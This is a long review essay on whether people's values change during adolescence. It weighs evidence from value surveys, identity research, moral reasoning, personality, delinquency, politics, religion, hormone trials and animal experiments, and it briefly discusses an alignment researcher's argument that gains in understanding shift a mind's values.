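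Following the same people avoids this confusion but introduces another, because everyone in a single age group lives through the same events at the same age. The Israeli pupils were 14 in 2011 and 16 in 2014, so the effect of anything that happened in the country in between could be mistaken for an effect of age. For example, Döring and colleagues report that after terror attacks and war, adolescents put more weight on values linked to anxiety. The rise in the importance of power is less likely to be due to such events, because it also appeared in a separate group of students several years later.

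Values keep changing after 18. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) analysed two long German studies, one of highly educated peace activists and one of the general population. They found that all four groups of values kept changing until about 40, though more slowly than in youth. Self-transcendence and conservation rose with age, and self-enhancement fell. In the Dutch study, too, the youngest adults gradually gave less weight to power and stimulation and more to benevolence and security. On average, then, the adolescent rise in self-enhancement and decline in benevolence later reverse.

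## Identity exploration, moral judgement and personality

Values questionnaires ask teenagers to rate goals that a researcher chose in advance, so they could miss changes in how teenagers live. Psychologists have also studied how young people settle on careers and beliefs, how they reason about right and wrong, how they treat other people, and how their personalities develop. If adolescence overturned what people care about, we would expect at least some of these studies to show bigger changes than the questionnaires did.

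### Forming an identity

Erik Erikson, the psychoanalyst who made the phrase "identity crisis" famous, thought that the main task of adolescence was to form an identity, a sense of being the same person in different situations and over time. *Dynamics of Identity Development in Adolescence* (Branje, de Moor and colleagues, 2021) describes a process in which adolescents re-examine the people and roles they identified with as children, consider alternatives, and commit to some of them. Erikson expected a period of doubt before any firm commitment.

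In 1966 the psychologist James Marcia turned this idea into something an interviewer could score. He sorted people into four identity statuses according to whether they had explored alternatives and whether they had committed themselves.

| | Committed | Not committed |
|---|---|---|
| Has explored, or is exploring | Achievement | Moratorium |
| Has not explored | Foreclosure | Diffusion |

A girl who plans to take over her parents' bakery and has never considered anything else is in foreclosure. If she had tried two other jobs before choosing the bakery, she would be in achievement. Her brother is in moratorium if he is agonising over which of three courses to apply for, and in diffusion if he has no plans and isn't looking for any.

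### How many people change status

*Identity status change during adolescence and young adulthood* (Kroger, Martinussen and Marcia, 2010) combined 124 studies from four decades. In the studies that followed the same people over time, an average of 36 per cent moved towards achievement, 15 per cent moved away from it, and 49 per cent kept the same status. In studies that compared different ages, the share of people in moratorium, the status of active exploration, rose until 19 and then fell. Many people had still not reached achievement as young adults.

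A Dutch project found even less movement. Meeus, van de Schoot and colleagues (2010), in *On the progression and stability of adolescent identity formation*, questioned 1,313 adolescents five times, covering the ages 12 to 20, and 63 per cent kept the same status throughout. They used more than four statuses, which should have made changes easier to detect.

Some of the apparent movement is also noise. Larsson, Carlsson and colleagues (2026), in *Change Within Stability*, interviewed 105 Swedes about their identity at 25, 29, 33 and 39, and had a second researcher re-score 20 of the interviews from each round. At 25 and 29, the two scorers agreed on 85 per cent of them. At that rate of disagreement, roughly 15 per cent of people would seem to change status between two interviews even if they had not changed. The true share of adolescents who change status is probably well below the 51 per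 cent implied by the meta-analysis.

Erikson's period of doubt does occur, but not in everyone. Branje and colleagues describe a study in which Dutch adolescents answered questions about their identity every day during 15 separate weeks over five years. About half had fairly strong and steady commitments throughout, while the other half went through a temporary dip in mid-adolescence. There is also some evidence that doubt is useful, since adolescents who reconsidered their relationships more than usual in one year tended to report stronger commitments to them in the next. For others, doubt continues past adolescence. *Daily Identity Dynamics in Adolescence Shaping Identity in Emerging Adulthood*, which followed young people for 11 years, identified a group who were still in moratorium after adolescence.

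Differences between people also become stable early. According to *Stability and Change in Identity Formation Through Adolescence*, rank-order stability in how much people commit, explore and reconsider was already quite high in early to middle adolescence and did not increase afterwards.

### Adolescents who barely explore

Verschueren, Rassart and colleagues (2017), in *Identity Statuses throughout Adolescence and Emerging Adulthood*, grouped 7,906 Flemish people aged 14 to 30 by their answers to a questionnaire about exploration and commitment. Two of the six resulting groups did little exploring. One, about 15 per cent of the sample, had strong commitments, while the other, 13 per cent, had neither commitments nor much concern about lacking them. Together, these two groups made up 30 per cent of high school students and 22 per cent of college students.

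These groups depend on how people compare with the rest of the sample, so "little exploring" here means less than average. Interviews give a much more extreme result. Philip Meilman classed 64 per cent of the fifteen-year-olds he interviewed as in diffusion, 32 per cent as in foreclosure and none as in moratorium, according to figures reproduced in *The Four "Identity Statuses"*, a teaching page from the University of Western Ontario. He interviewed only 25 young men at each age, but his result suggests that a fifteen-year-old can report on a questionnaire that he has considered several plans without having seriously searched for any.

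Larsson and colleagues note that foreclosure, or commitment without exploration, remains common after adolescence and tends to go with high well-being. In their own study, 35 per cent of participants held the same committed status, either foreclosure or achievement, at all four ages.

### What exploration changes

A person's identity status describes how she came to her commitments and how firmly she holds them, but not what they are. A boy who plans at 14 to join the army because his father did, and at 18 to become a priest because his uncle did, is in foreclosure both times, although his plans have changed. A girl who wants to be a vet, doubts it for a year and then decides on it after all has moved from foreclosure through moratorium to achievement, but her plan is the same. So whether a person's status has changed does not show whether her values have.

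The content of the questions is more informative. One statement in the Flemish questionnaire was "I regularly think over a number of different plans for the future". The Swedish interviewers asked about work, romantic relationships, parenthood and the balance between work and family. Most of these questions are about how to live, and a teenager who wants to help people can weigh nursing against teaching without doubting that aim. Verschueren and colleagues describe one form of exploration as re-evaluating a commitment in the light of one's beliefs and values, which requires already having some beliefs and values.

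This makes exploration look mainly like a search for means, or for a way to combine several things a person already wants, although the line between finding means and changing ends is not sharp. Deciding whether work or family comes first is a choice about priorities, and a teenager who explores a religion may come to care about things that meant nothing to her before. Identity status can't be used to measure how often that happens, because it leaves out what people commit themselves to.

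### Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning

Research on moral judgement does look at content, or at least at the reasons people give. Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist, began in the 1950s by interviewing 72 boys in Chicago aged 10, 13 and 16. In his best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz can't afford the drug that might save his dying wife, so he breaks into the druggist's shop to steal it. Kohlberg was more interested in a boy's reasons than in whether he approved of the theft. *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985) describes the stages into which Kohlberg sorted the answers.

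| Stage | What makes an act right | Why a life has value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Authorities allow it and nobody gets punished | Authorities say so |
| 2 | It serves a person's interests or is a fair exchange | The person is useful to you |
| 3 | It comes from good motives, such as love | Somebody loves the person |
| 4 | It upholds the law and the social order | Society or religion values life |
| 5 | It respects basic rights and fair procedures | Life matters for its own sake |

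Kohlberg also proposed a sixth stage, based on universal principles of justice, but stopped scoring it because hardly anyone reasoned that way consistently.

Anne Colby, Kohlberg and two colleagues published the main follow-up in 1983, after retesting 58 of the boys every three or four years for 20 years. They used seven of the boys to develop a new scoring manual and tested it on the other 51. None of the 51 skipped a stage, and only about 6 per cent showed signs of going backwards. Crain reports that other studies of this kind found similar results, with up to 15 per cent going backwards.

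The graph in Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, drawn from these data, shows that reasoning at stages 1 and 2 became much less common in early adolescence. Stage 3 reasoning became more common and then declined, while stage 4 reasoning increased steadily into young adulthood. Few participants reached stage 5.

The orderly sequence is partly a result of the scoring. Earlier follow-ups had found that some people skipped stages or went backwards, so Kohlberg revised the manual and some definitions of the stages. Stage 4 was the most common stage by age 16 under the old manual, but not until the men were in their twenties and thirties under the new one. Testing the manual on boys whose answers had not been used to develop it was a sensible safeguard. But if changing the manual can move a stage by a decade, the ages given for the stages are not very reliable. The sample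 was also entirely male.

I doubt that another person's life starts as an instrumental value for children and later becomes a terminal one, as the right-hand column of the table suggests if read literally. A ten-year-old whose mother is seriously ill is not mainly worried about who will cook dinner, even if he gives that sort of reason when a stranger asks him about Heinz. Kohlberg asked children to justify a judgement, and people can care about something long before they can explain why.

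Several findings support this reading. James Rest showed adolescents arguments from different stages, and they preferred the highest-stage one even when they didn't fully understand it. In 1981 Judith Smetana reported that preschool children already regarded hitting as wrong even if no rule forbade it, which a child who cared only about authority and punishment would not do. A person's verdict can also change and then change back. At stage 1, nearly all children oppose Heinz's theft because stealing is against the law. Many stage 3 teenagers approve of it because he loves his wife, and many stage 4 adults oppose it again because society would fall apart if everyone broke the law when they felt like it.

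So the stages mainly describe how people reason about morality. That reasoning can still affect what they do, as the changing verdicts on Heinz suggest, but people often act differently from how they talk. Augusto Blasi reviewed 75 studies in 1980 and concluded that moral reasoning and moral behaviour are related, though other factors clearly affect whether people act on their reasoning.

### Kindness and empathy

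Jolien Van der Graaff and colleagues questioned 497 Dutch adolescents every year from age 13 to 18 about two sides of empathy. Perspective taking is the effort to see things as someone else does, and empathic concern is feeling sorry for people in trouble.

Perspective taking increased, more steeply in girls than in boys. Girls' empathic concern stayed about the same, while boys' fell between early and mid-adolescence and then returned to its earlier level. A 2018 paper on the same group reported that helpful behaviour rose until about 16 in girls and 17 in boys. The boys' dip in concern was temporary, and their helpfulness was not falling at the time, so the dip may be only weak evidence for the stereotype of the callous teenager.

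Nancy Eisenberg and colleagues observed 32 preschool children and followed them into their early twenties. Children who shared spontaneously at four or five tended to describe themselves as more helpful and sympathetic as young adults. The estimate is rough because the sample was small, and the study relied heavily on self-report, but adolescence evidently did not erase the differences between the children.

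### Delinquency that ends and delinquency that lasts

The steep rise in offending during the teens looks like the clearest evidence that teenagers' values change. In 1993 Terrie Moffitt, a psychologist who works on a long-term study of about 1,000 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, proposed that two kinds of offender make up the teenage peak.

A small group behaves badly from early childhood onwards. Moffitt traced their trouble to subtle problems in brain development, made worse by difficult homes, and expected them to go on offending as adults. A much larger group offends only during adolescence, which she attributed to the gap between physical maturity and adult status. In her account, a fifteen-year-old has an adult's body but can't earn a proper living or decide much for himself. Delinquent classmates seem to have escaped these limits, so he copies them. He stops later because adult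 life offers better ways to get what he wanted.

In the Dunedin sample, about 10 per cent of the boys belonged to the early-starting group and 26 per cent to the group that started in adolescence. When Moffitt and her colleagues followed them up at age 26, the early starters were doing worst, with the most serious violence. The men who had started in adolescence still had more trouble with money, drugs and property crime than men who had never been delinquent.

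Researchers have since questioned how separate the groups are. Robert Sampson and John Laub followed 500 men who had been in reform schools as boys in the 1940s. They found that nearly all eventually stopped offending, even those whose childhoods would have predicted lifelong crime, so "persistent" offending is a matter of degree.

On Moffitt's account, neither group's values change much. Early starters continue as they began. Most of the rest want independence and respect, as other teenagers do, but pursue them in harmful ways for a few years. Her explanation is partly guesswork about motives, since a boy who steals a car might also have stopped caring about its owner. Still, most of those who start in adolescence later return to ordinary life, which would be surprising if they had lost all concern for other people.

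### The dip in personality

Personality traits are lasting tendencies to behave and feel in certain ways. Psychologists usually group them under five headings, the Big Five. Conscientiousness means being organised and reliable, and agreeableness means being friendly and cooperative. Neuroticism is a tendency to worry and become upset, extraversion is roughly outgoingness and energy, and openness is interest in art and ideas.

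From late adolescence onwards, people become on average more conscientious, more agreeable and less neurotic. According to the disruption hypothesis, this process temporarily reverses in early adolescence, because children face new demands and more freedom before they can handle them. Christopher Soto and colleagues reported such a dip in 2011 after comparing the online questionnaire responses of more than 1.2 million people aged 10 to 65.

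Steinsbekk, Wichstrøm and von Soest (2025), in *Personality From Age 10 to 16 years*, tested the hypothesis on 805 young people in Trondheim, Norway, who described themselves at about 10, 12, 14 and 16. Conscientiousness and agreeableness did not change significantly between 10 and 12. The table shows the changes from 12 to 16, in points on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Trait | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
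| Conscientiousness | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| Agreeableness | −0.16 | −0.20 |
| Neuroticism | +0.36 | 0.00 |
| Extraversion | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| Openness | −0.37 | −0.10 |

Most of these results fit the hypothesis, but the falls in conscientiousness and agreeableness are small. The questionnaire has nine statements for each of these traits, so a boy's score would drop by about 0.2 if he changed two answers by one step each. The girls' rise in neuroticism is larger. The last round took place in 2019 and 2020, so the pandemic may have affected some answers.

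The Norwegian study ended before any recovery could appear. In a Belgian study of 510 children, conscientiousness fell from age 10 to 15 and benevolence (kindness to others) fell from age 9 to 14, and both then rose. Conscientiousness and agreeableness also fell among 2,761 German pupils between the ages of about 11 and 14, and among the Spanish pupils in *An Investigation of Five Types of Personality Trait Continuity* between 12 and 15.

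In several Dutch samples, by contrast, agreeableness rose throughout adolescence. The difference may be partly due to the shorter questionnaire these studies used, which was made up of adjectives. In 2022 Wiebke Bleidorn and colleagues published a meta-analysis of personality change across the lifespan, drawing on 276 samples and about 240,000 people. Steinsbekk and colleagues summarise its results for ages 10 to 20 as a modest rise in most traits, with a dip only in conscientiousness. I would trust that dip more than the one in agreeableness. However, the meta-analysis treated those ten years as one period, so it might have missed a short fall in agreeableness followed by a rise.

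A trait can dip without a change in values. In Norway, the fall in conscientiousness between ages 12 and 14 came from self-discipline, while orderliness changed less. A boy may want good marks as much as ever and still put off his homework, especially as the amount of it increases. Agreeableness is closer to a value because it includes altruism, which fell in both sexes between 14 and 16. This matches the relative decline in benevolence in the value studies, so two kinds of questionnaire suggest that concern for other people's welfare declines slightly in mid-adolescence. Compliance, another part of agreeableness, fell earlier, between 12 and 14.

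The personality trait openness and the value openness to change are largely different things, so the findings on the trait need not contradict the value studies, in which openness to change rises from about age 7. A fourteen-year-old can easily score lower on the trait because she has lost interest in painting, while becoming more determined to run her own life.

### Politics, religion and parents

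Political and religious convictions are more recognisable as commitments than a score for agreeableness is. In 1965 Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi surveyed a national sample of American high school seniors and their parents. Parents' and children's party loyalties correlated at 0.47, their views on whether the federal government should help to integrate schools at 0.34, and their views on whether people should be free to give speeches against religion at only 0.05. The teenagers had largely adopted their parents' party loyalties, but much less of the reasoning that might go with them.

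Later interviews with the same people showed that party loyalty was considerably less stable between about 18 and 26 than in the following decade. Political scientists call the earlier period the impressionable years. Theodore Newcomb documented a famous example in the 1930s among students at Bennington College in Vermont. Most of the women came from conservative families. In the 1936 presidential election, 62 per cent of first-year students favoured the Republican candidate, compared with about 15 per cent of those in their last two years. When researchers traced the women decades later, most were still on the left.

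The Bennington study shows that a new community can shift people's politics for life. But the college was small and unusual, with very politically engaged teachers, and students who chose to stay may have been more open to its influence. A vote also doesn't reveal what somebody cares about most. A student might have changed sides because she had learned more about poverty, or because her new friends admired Roosevelt, while her concern for the poor stayed the same.

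Children can resemble their parents because of upbringing or shared genes. In 2009 Peter Hatemi and colleagues compared identical and non-identical twins of different ages. Among twins under 18, family surroundings explained much of their political similarity, and genes appeared to explain almost nothing. Genetic differences began to matter in early adulthood, at about the age when people leave home. Teenagers may therefore express their parents' politics until they have the freedom to develop their own.

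In 2019 the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,811 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 and one parent of each. About eight in ten children of Catholic parents were Catholic too, and the share was similar for evangelical Protestants. Teenagers also went to services about as often as their parents. Yet only 24 per cent of them called religion very important, compared with 43 per cent of the parents. Many presumably attended because their family did. The gap could close as they grow older, or it could last, since each recent generation of Americans has been less religious than the one before.

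Jeremy Uecker, Mark Regnerus and Margaret Vaaler (2007) studied how religious life changes after people leave home, using a large survey that followed the same Americans from their teens into early adulthood. Roughly seven in ten attended services less often, but only about one in five said that religion had become less important to them, and about one in six had given up their affiliation. On these figures, most of the visible change was in habits, and attendance alone would overstate the loss of faith.

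Some people lose their faith or find one, and their values can then change profoundly. A young man who leaves a strict church may give up obedience to God as the purpose of his life, which is a clear loss of a terminal value. The survey suggests that changes on this scale affect a minority, at least in the United States at that time.

### What rarely changes and what often does

Plans, habits and loyalties to groups change most. In the years around the end of school, people commonly reconsider a career, attend church less and become less attached to their parents' political party. They become less willing to obey before then. Self-discipline often slips for a few years and then recovers. These findings come from repeated surveys of the same people. Some of the changes are small, and the age at which they happen varies by country.

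Concern for family and friends seems to last. Benevolence ranks near the top in most samples in studies of values, even in mid-adolescence, when its score slips a little. Andrew Fuligni and Sara Pedersen (2002) asked 745 young Americans about their duty to help, support and respect their families, first in the last year of high school and again about two years later. On average, this sense of duty had become stronger. Friends gain influence during the teens, but young people seem to divide their time and loyalty differently rather than stop caring about their parents.

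The evidence on aversion to cruelty is only indirect. Daniel Nagin and Richard Tremblay (1999) analysed yearly teacher ratings of 1,037 boys from poor districts of Montreal, from age 6 to 15. About 4 per cent were often physically aggressive throughout. Most of the others became less aggressive with age or were hardly ever aggressive, and the researchers found no group of boys who first became violent in adolescence. But a boy can avoid fights because he fears getting hurt, and teenagers who never hit anyone can still be cruel, for instance by repeatedly excluding a classmate.

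Nobody seems to have asked the same people at 10, 15 and 20 whether suffering bothers them for its own sake, or whether they would still care about their parents if they got nothing in return. Long-term studies record how much people help, how sympathetic they say they are and how highly they rate kindness, all of which could stay the same while the reasons behind them changed. People plausibly keep their deepest attachments as they grow up, and the evidence on behaviour fits that view, but it is still partly an inference from things that are easier to measure.

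## Whether better reasoning causes the change in values

Reasoning improves in adolescence and priorities shift somewhat, but the objection holds only if better reasoning causes much of that shift. There are three possible explanations. On the reasoning account, a teenager who understands more revises what she cares about. On the puberty account, hormones change her drives on a biological schedule while her reasoning improves separately. On the surroundings account, new schools, friends and freedoms change her values. All three could be partly true, but their predictions differ.

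| | Reasoning account | Puberty account | Surroundings account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who changes most among people of one age | Those whose reasoning has improved most | Those furthest into puberty | Those whose company or freedom has changed most |
| When values change fastest | When understanding grows fastest | During puberty | After moves such as leaving home |
| Differences between cultures | Follow differences in learning | Small | Large |

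### Benson-Tilsen's dilemma

The most developed argument for the reasoning account comes from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher who writes online as tsvibt. In 2022 he argued that when a mind gains a great deal of understanding, its values shift if it fully absorbs the new understanding, and it ends up in conflict with itself if it keeps it separate.

Learning new ideas can change people's values because they can only value what they have concepts for. Suppose a nine-year-old wants cake shared fairly, which to her means equal slices. At fifteen she learns about wages, and her old idea doesn't settle whether a surgeon should earn more than a cleaner. She could extend it to mean equal pay, or pay according to effort. Either extension would be reasonable, and a friend who started with the same idea might choose the other one.

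Keeping new understanding separate causes conflict because knowledge is useless until some part of the mind applies it, and that part may have its own aims. People also learn most of what they know from others. A boy who learns salesmanship from his uncle may pick up the habit of seeing everyone as a customer, which will conflict with how he treats his friends. Knowledge can also serve goals that nobody had in mind when they looked for it, as when physicists' curiosity about radiation made nuclear weapons possible.

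Benson-Tilsen allows that a mind could avoid this problem by acting on new understanding only when the consequences have a clear meaning in its old concepts. The fifteen-year-old would then have firm views about cake and none about inheritance tax, which would protect her old value but leave most of her new questions unanswered. He also suspects that human values must be compatible with growing understanding, though he does not explain how.

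*Ah Motiva 2*, a later essay by tsvibt, discusses a more promising way out, which is to have values about how to decide. People who value parliamentary government want a parliament to settle new questions, even ones nobody has thought of yet, so novelty need not threaten the value. But the process has to be able to take in what is new. A parliament that can't understand a powerful technology will lose control to people who can. Similarly, a teenager who values talking things through with people she trusts can apply that to sex, money and politics, whereas one who values doing what her grandmother says may find that her grandmother can't answer many of her questions.

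The dilemma is weaker as an account of teenagers than as a warning about very capable minds. It concerns large gains in understanding, with no estimate of how large they must be. Physics students seem to learn a strange new picture of matter without changing their tastes. Benson-Tilsen also uses "values" to mean almost any way that part of a mind steers the rest of it or the world. In that sense, learning a shortcut to school changes a child's values a little, but it need not change what she treats as important across situations.

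tsvibt (2023), in *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty*, suggests that values and understanding may not separate cleanly at all, especially before a growing mind has settled on the kind of world it wants. If so, asking whether a teenager's reasoning changes her values is partly asking whether something causes itself. The questionnaire studies give some reason to doubt this, since seven-year-olds already distinguish the same ten values as adults, long before they have an adult's understanding.

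### Evidence that reasoning changes values

No published study seems to have measured both reasoning and values repeatedly through adolescence and tested whether gains in reasoning lead to changes in values. The closest studies examine only part of this link.

Ian Deary and colleagues (2008) found that, among 7,070 British people born in 1970, those who had scored higher on intelligence tests at age 10 held more liberal and less traditional social attitudes at 30, partly because they had gained more qualifications. The study compares people of different ability, so it doesn't show what happens when one person's ability grows. Gaining qualifications also puts people in new company, which might have changed their attitudes by itself.

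In 1980 Lawrence Walker tested whether children need certain thinking skills before their moral reasoning can advance. He exposed children in grades 4 to 7 to arguments from Kohlberg's stage 3, which judges an act by its motives. Only children who had begun to reason formally and could take another person's perspective later used such arguments themselves. Better thinking therefore seems to let children use new moral arguments, but they also needed to hear them from someone.

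In the clearest experiment, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 university students to read about and discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Among students whose campus food receipts were available, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. Reading and discussing arguments for a short time can therefore change what people do. But the students had not become better at reasoning in a few weeks. Many probably cared about animal suffering already and now saw how it applied to their lunch, so they changed what they bought without changing their values.

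Daniel and colleagues found that young people with less coherent values change them more. The reasoning account would also predict this, since a person who notices a conflict between her values has a reason to revise them. But older children should be better at noticing such conflicts, so the link should strengthen with age, and it did not.

A direct test would follow several thousand children from about 8 to 20. Each year, researchers would test their reasoning, ask them to rank their values, measure their pubertal stage and hormones, and record changes of school, friends and freedom. They could then estimate

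change in values = b × gain in reasoning + c × progress through puberty + d × change in surroundings + everything else

where the gains come from one year and the change in values from the next. The reasoning account predicts that b is well above zero, the puberty account that c is, and the surroundings account that d is. The left-hand side should measure how much a person's ranking changes, regardless of direction, so that opposite changes don't cancel out.

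Even this study could mislead, because an inspiring teacher might both improve pupils' reasoning and persuade them to adopt a cause. An experiment that trained reasoning would be better, but training usually improves the trained task much more than reasoning in general. School entry dates offer a partial substitute. Children born a few days apart, on either side of the cut-off, are almost the same age and on average at the same stage of puberty, but one group has had an extra year of school. That group also has older classmates, so the comparison can't fully separate the effects of reasoning from those of surroundings.

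### Separating puberty from age

Puberty is the process by which people become able to reproduce, while adolescence also includes mental and social changes. The University at Buffalo's *Don’t blame adolescent social behavior on hormones* (2018) explains that the two happen together, which makes it hard to tell whether puberty causes the other changes or merely coincides with them. But according to *Examining Pubertal and Cognitive Differences in Adolescent Depressive Symptoms*, some girls begin puberty at 8 or 9 and some boys not until 13 or 14, so researchers can compare children of the same age who are at different stages of puberty.

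Such comparisons mostly find small effects of puberty on behaviour. In *A Longitudinal Study of Multidimensional Prosocial Behavior During Adolescence*, risk taking increased with both age and pubertal stage, but only the increase with age remained when the researchers controlled for the other factor. *Reward sensitivity and internalizing symptoms during the transition to puberty* examined more than 11,000 American children aged 9 and 10. Those further into puberty for their age described themselves as more responsive to rewards, but the standardised effects were only 0.04 to 0.06, so early puberty accounted for less than half of one per cent of the variation in the children's answers.

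Puberty helps explain brain structure. *Pubertal timing and tempo differentially influence cortical and subcortical maturation in adolescence* found differences in brain development that age alone did not account for, but differences in structure don't show what someone wants.

These studies could miss a real effect. In the Leiden project, age and pubertal stage correlated at 0.78, so age accounted for about 61 per cent of the variation in stage, leaving only 39 per cent to help separate the two. The measurements are also imprecise. *Puberty, not age, marks the start of adolescent brain structural remodeling* points out that the usual questionnaires combine signs such as height, hair and skin changes, some of which depend heavily on factors other than puberty.

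### Testosterone and the response to reward

Hormone levels measure puberty more directly than visible signs do. *The relationship between pubertal hormones and brain plasticity* notes that the accumbens responded more strongly to winning in Leiden volunteers with more testosterone. But once the researchers allowed for age, adding testosterone did not improve their statistical model. Testosterone may have seemed important only because older teenagers have more of it.

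Other results conflict. *Raging Hormones*, a review, describes a study in which larger testosterone responses were associated with less striatal activity on rewarded trials, although the reward had no bearing on how to do the task. In *A brief child-friendly reward task reliably activates the ventral striatum*, the response to reward varied with age in one of two samples but not with pubertal stage in either.

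Testosterone may also affect choices by another route, making teenagers more impatient without making them value rewards more. Laube, Lorenz and van den Bos (2019), in *Pubertal testosterone correlates with adolescent impatience and dorsal striatal activity*, found that adolescents with more testosterone leaned towards smaller rewards that came sooner. Testosterone levels were related to activity in the dorsal (upper) striatum but not the ventral (lower) striatum, and the researchers suggest that the hormone affects local control processes.

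All these studies are correlational, but Erno Hermans and colleagues (2010) ran an experiment in which they gave testosterone to healthy women. The hormone increased the response of the ventral striatum while the women waited for a possible reward. Testosterone can therefore affect the reward system directly, at least in adults and for a few hours, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference between a ten-year-old and a fifteen-year-old testosterone explains.

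### Giving hormones to teenagers

An American trial came closer to an experiment on puberty. *Estrogen or testosterone increases self-reported aggressive behaviors in hypogonadal adolescents* (1997) reports on 35 boys and 14 girls whose bodies made too little sex hormone. The boys received testosterone and the girls oestrogen in three-month blocks, alternating with placebo, at doses that imitated early, middle and late puberty. The teenagers reported more physical aggression and aggressive impulses when taking the hormones, but the hormones had no detectable effect on verbal aggression.

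The effects on sexuality were surprisingly weak, given that a new sexual drive is the change in wants that seems most obviously due to hormones. *Effects of estrogen or testosterone on self-reported sexual responses and behaviors* (Finkelstein, Susman and colleagues, 1998) analysed 39 boys and 16 girls. At the two higher doses, testosterone increased boys' nocturnal emissions and touching. At the highest dose, oestrogen increased girls' necking. The researchers found no other effects of treatment on sexual behaviour or responses. Three months may be too short for desire to develop, and any effects that lasted into the placebo months would have made treatment and placebo look more alike.

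This trial randomized the order of treatment, so it is the best human evidence for the puberty account. It shows that hormones can strengthen impulses within months, which better reasoning is unlikely to explain. But an aggressive impulse is not a value, and a boy who feels like hitting people more often may not approve of it any more than he did before. Hormones can also affect beliefs. *The role of sex hormone replacement therapy on self-perceived competence in adolescents* (2001) found that treatment affected how competent the teenagers felt in particular areas, and confidence can make someone take more risks even if his desires haven't changed.

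### Early puberty as a natural experiment

If hormones drive the changes of adolescence, children who enter puberty early should change early. They do in one respect, substance use. *Timing and tempo of pubertal development and substance use in adolescence* cites many studies in which early developers were more likely to smoke, drink or take drugs.

Early puberty, unlike treatment in the hormone trial, is not randomly assigned. *Experience-dependent neurodevelopment of self-regulation in adolescence* notes that experience can bring puberty forward or delay it, so a difficult childhood might cause both early puberty and early drinking. The Danish researchers who studied substance use add that people may treat a child differently once her body visibly changes. For example, sixteen-year-olds may invite a twelve-year-old who looks their age to a party.

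In the Dunedin study, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues (1993) found that girls who had their first period early were more likely to break rules and the law, but mainly if they went to mixed schools rather than girls' schools. Parents choose schools, so the comparison isn't perfect. But the same biological change seems to have had different effects depending on whether the girls went to school with boys, which is hard to explain if hormones alone set their new goals.

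### Delaying or removing puberty in animals

Animal experiments can separate puberty from age much more thoroughly. Siberian hamsters raised with long days mature quickly, while those raised with short days delay puberty by several months. *Dissociation of Puberty and Adolescent Social Development in a Seasonally Breeding Species* (Paul et al., 2018) used this difference to study the age at which young hamsters switch from play to aggression.

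Neither short days nor removal of the sex glands before puberty changed the age at which hamsters switched from play to aggression, and hamsters kept in short days completed the switch before they reached puberty. Hormones affected only the amount of play and aggression. Both treatments increased play in young hamsters and reduced aggression in males. The timing of the switch therefore depends on something other than puberty.

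*The scheduling of adolescence with Netrin-1 and UNC5C* (Hoops, Kyne and colleagues, 2024) used the same species to study the dopamine fibres that grow into the prefrontal cortex during adolescence. It also measured risk taking by how willing the animals were to enter the lit half of a box.

| | Puberty | Growth of dopamine fibres | Peak in risk taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer males | Early | From between 15 and 80 days | About 50 days |
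| Winter males | Late | After 80 days | After 80 days |
| Summer females | Early | Between 15 and 80 days | Before 80 days |
| Winter females | Late | Before 15 days | Before 80 days, but later than in summer females |

In males, short days delayed puberty, risk taking and the growth of dopamine fibres, as the puberty account predicts. In females, short days delayed puberty and risk taking but made dopamine fibres grow earlier, so at least two biological schedules must be involved. Even the results in males don't prove that hormones cause risk taking, because day length might affect each process separately.

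Results from other species are mixed. *Effects of suppressing gonadal hormones on response to novel objects* found that blocking sex hormones made adolescent male rats less attracted to new objects but had no significant effect on females. In male sheep, *Peripubertal GnRH and testosterone co-treatment leads to increased familiarity preferences* reports that blocking the signal that starts puberty did not prevent the usual changes in how the animals approached new objects.

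Some of these experiments also test the puberty account's assumption that reasoning develops independently of puberty. In *Adolescent and adult mice use both incremental reinforcement learning*, male mice castrated before puberty learned just as well in adulthood as other males, although their strategy differed somewhat. But *Coming of age in the frontal cortex*, a review of rodent research, concludes that puberty also shapes the frontal cortex. If this applies to people, hormones could affect both drives and reasoning, and the two would change together even if neither caused the other.

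These experiments are evidence about drives more than values, because hamsters have no long-term plans to revise. But they show that behaviour can change at a fixed age without puberty and presumably without any new insight.

### Adolescent turmoil across cultures

The surroundings account comes from an old dispute about whether adolescence is turbulent everywhere. In 1904 the American psychologist G. Stanley Hall described adolescence as a time of "storm and stress". He expected turmoil everywhere because he believed that each person's growth repeats the history of the species and that adolescence corresponds to a turbulent period in that history.

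Margaret Mead, an anthropologist, went to American Samoa in 1925 to test this. In *Coming of Age in Samoa* (1928), she reported that most girls there grew up calmly. She thought this was mainly because they had few choices to make. An American girl had to choose among rival religions, moral codes and careers, while a Samoan girl mostly did what her older relatives had done.

Derek Freeman attacked Mead's book in 1983, five years after her death. He described Samoa as strict and often violent, with high adolescent delinquency, and later argued that Mead's informants had fooled her by joking about their sex lives. But much of his evidence came from other islands and later decades. Paul Shankman examined the interviews Freeman cited for the joking claim and concluded that they didn't support it. Martin Orans, another critic, judged many of Mead's claims too vague to test. Mead's study is therefore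 weak evidence that Samoan adolescence was calm, but Freeman didn't establish that it was stormy either.

Alice Schlegel and Herbert Barry's (1991) broader comparison of anthropologists' accounts of 186 pre-industrial societies supports Mead's general point. Nearly all the societies recognised a stage between childhood and adulthood, but in more than half, young males showed no notable antisocial behaviour. Visiting anthropologists may have missed some trouble, and well-behaved teenagers may still change their values. But if puberty alone caused delinquency, it should have appeared in nearly all of these societies.

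Jeffrey Arnett (1999) reviewed research on conflict with parents, moodiness and risky behaviour. He concluded that all three are more common in adolescence than at other ages, but that many teenagers experience little of them and that culture affects how common they are. This fits Steinberg's international survey, in which sensation seeking rose through the teens. Biology may make teenagers almost everywhere want more excitement, while their surroundings determine whether this leads to crime, hunting or exams.

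Evidence about values is more relevant here than evidence about turmoil. In the Israeli study, self-direction became more important to Jewish pupils but not to Arab pupils of the same age. Both groups were going through puberty and presumably getting better at reasoning, so neither process can easily explain the difference.

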